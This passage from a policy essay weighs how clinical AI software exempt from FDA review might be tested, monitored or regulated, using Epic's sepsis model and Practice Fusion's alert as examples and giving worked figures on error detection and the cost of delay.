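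Congress could require makers to test their software with clinicians before they claim the exclusion. The FDA already suggests that some developers check whether users understand an explanation. A better test would be to plant errors in the advice and count how many the users catch. If 50 clinicians each reviewed ten cases, two of them with bad advice, there would be 100 chances to catch an error. If the clinicians caught 80, the true detection rate would probably be between 72 and 88 percent. A test of this size would be precise enough to identify a program whose errors most users miss, and a small company could afford it.

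The pass mark would be harder to set. Suppose one program is wrong once in 1,000 cases and clinicians catch half of its errors, while another is wrong 50 times in 1,000 and clinicians catch 90 percent. The second does much better on the test but lets ten times as many errors through to patients. A fair rule would have to depend on both the program's accuracy and its users' vigilance. Clinicians are also likely to catch more errors in a test than in ordinary work. No such test would have exposed the problem with Practice Fusion's menu, because the menu contained no single answer for a doctor to reject.

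Monitoring the software in use would have exposed the problem with Practice Fusion's alert. Within five months of the launch, the company knew how many patients had received each type of drug and how many had less pain afterwards, but it used the data to show a customer what the alert was worth. The same figures would have given a hospital or regulator a reason to investigate, though not proof, because patients on the strongest drugs may have had the worst pain to begin with. Counting how often clinicians override the software's advice is easier but reveals less, since a low rate can mean either good advice or careless review.

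Detecting harm usually takes more patients than one hospital has. Suppose a program raises the rate of a serious complication from 1 percent to 1.2 percent. Researchers would need about 43,000 patients treated with the program and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of statistical significance. A hospital with 2,000 such patients a year would need 43 years, while a network of 100 similar hospitals would need about five months. Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* describes a proposal for such a national network, modeled on the one the FDA uses to monitor the safety of medical products. It would need funding, and hospitals would have to share records and note which program was used for each patient.

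Some of this work could begin without a new law. Nine days after the FDA relaxed its guidance, Goodman and Morgan (2026) argued in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that research had to keep up with the use of these tools.

### Gottlieb's plan for academic medical centers

Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA when it issued its 2017 draft, argued in JAMA Health Forum that Congress should write a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. He opposed both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan. Gottlieb had already warned in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025) that the agency's approach could hold the technology back. UC Health's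 *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026) made a related request on behalf of the University of California's six academic health centers. It asked for regulatory sandboxes, which let an organization try out a product under relaxed rules and closer supervision.

The sepsis results give the plan some support. Accuracy varied between health systems, so a hospital that builds a model from its own records and uses it on its own patients avoids one common cause of failure. Academic centers also have statisticians and specialists who can check the work. But models can be less accurate at these centers. Epic's second version had its lowest AUCs at Michigan and Oregon, the two sites in the study that consisted only of large referral centers, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

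The center would also be judging its own product, a weakness that the local committees of 1997 would have shared. A company selling a nearly identical model might have to go through FDA review while the center did not. If the center gave its model to a community hospital, the patients there might differ from those it was built on, and the staff might have less time and training to question its advice. Congress would have to decide whether the lighter rules still applied when another hospital used the model, and what to do about programs that already meet the Cures Act criteria, because a new framework could add requirements for software that now has none.

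### The case for leaving exempt software alone

Any new duty would impose costs, and the experience of regulated companies suggests that they can be high. Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026) reports that some manufacturers have abandoned promising tools because of the cost and complexity of FDA authorization, while others design their products to stay outside the agency's jurisdiction. In *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), Dreyer and Hillis, two doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital, complain that the FDA promised a more modern approach to AI and then defended the existing system when a petition challenged it. ArentFox Schiff argues that the FDA's requirements favor vendors who can already meet them and speed up market consolidation. Even a modest testing rule would burden a company with two programmers more than it would burden Epic.

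These complaints are about devices. They are good evidence against repealing the exclusion and sending every drug interaction checker through premarket review, but weak evidence against a registration form. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* argues more broadly that strict rules could block tools capable of reducing diagnostic errors by 20 percent and clinician burnout by 30 percent. These figures come from pilot studies, and even if they are right for the tools tested, they do not apply to every program that would escape review.

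Epic's sepsis model gives critics of regulation a better argument. After outside researchers published bad results, Epic released a much better version without any order from the FDA. Epic had begun work on that version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, and many organizations kept the old model for years after the new one came out. Still, Epic might have taken longer if it had needed a new clearance for every revision.

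How much harm a delay does depends on the program. Suppose a program prevents 40 serious prescribing errors a month and causes five. If a review delays its use by six months, patients suffer 210 more errors. If the review also halves the number of errors the program causes, it prevents 2.5 a month once the program is in use, and takes seven years to offset the delay. If the program instead causes 30 errors a month, the same delay leads to 60 more errors, but the review then prevents 15 a month and offsets the delay in four months. A hospital cannot tell which kind of program it has unless someone counts the errors, which is possible while the program is in use.
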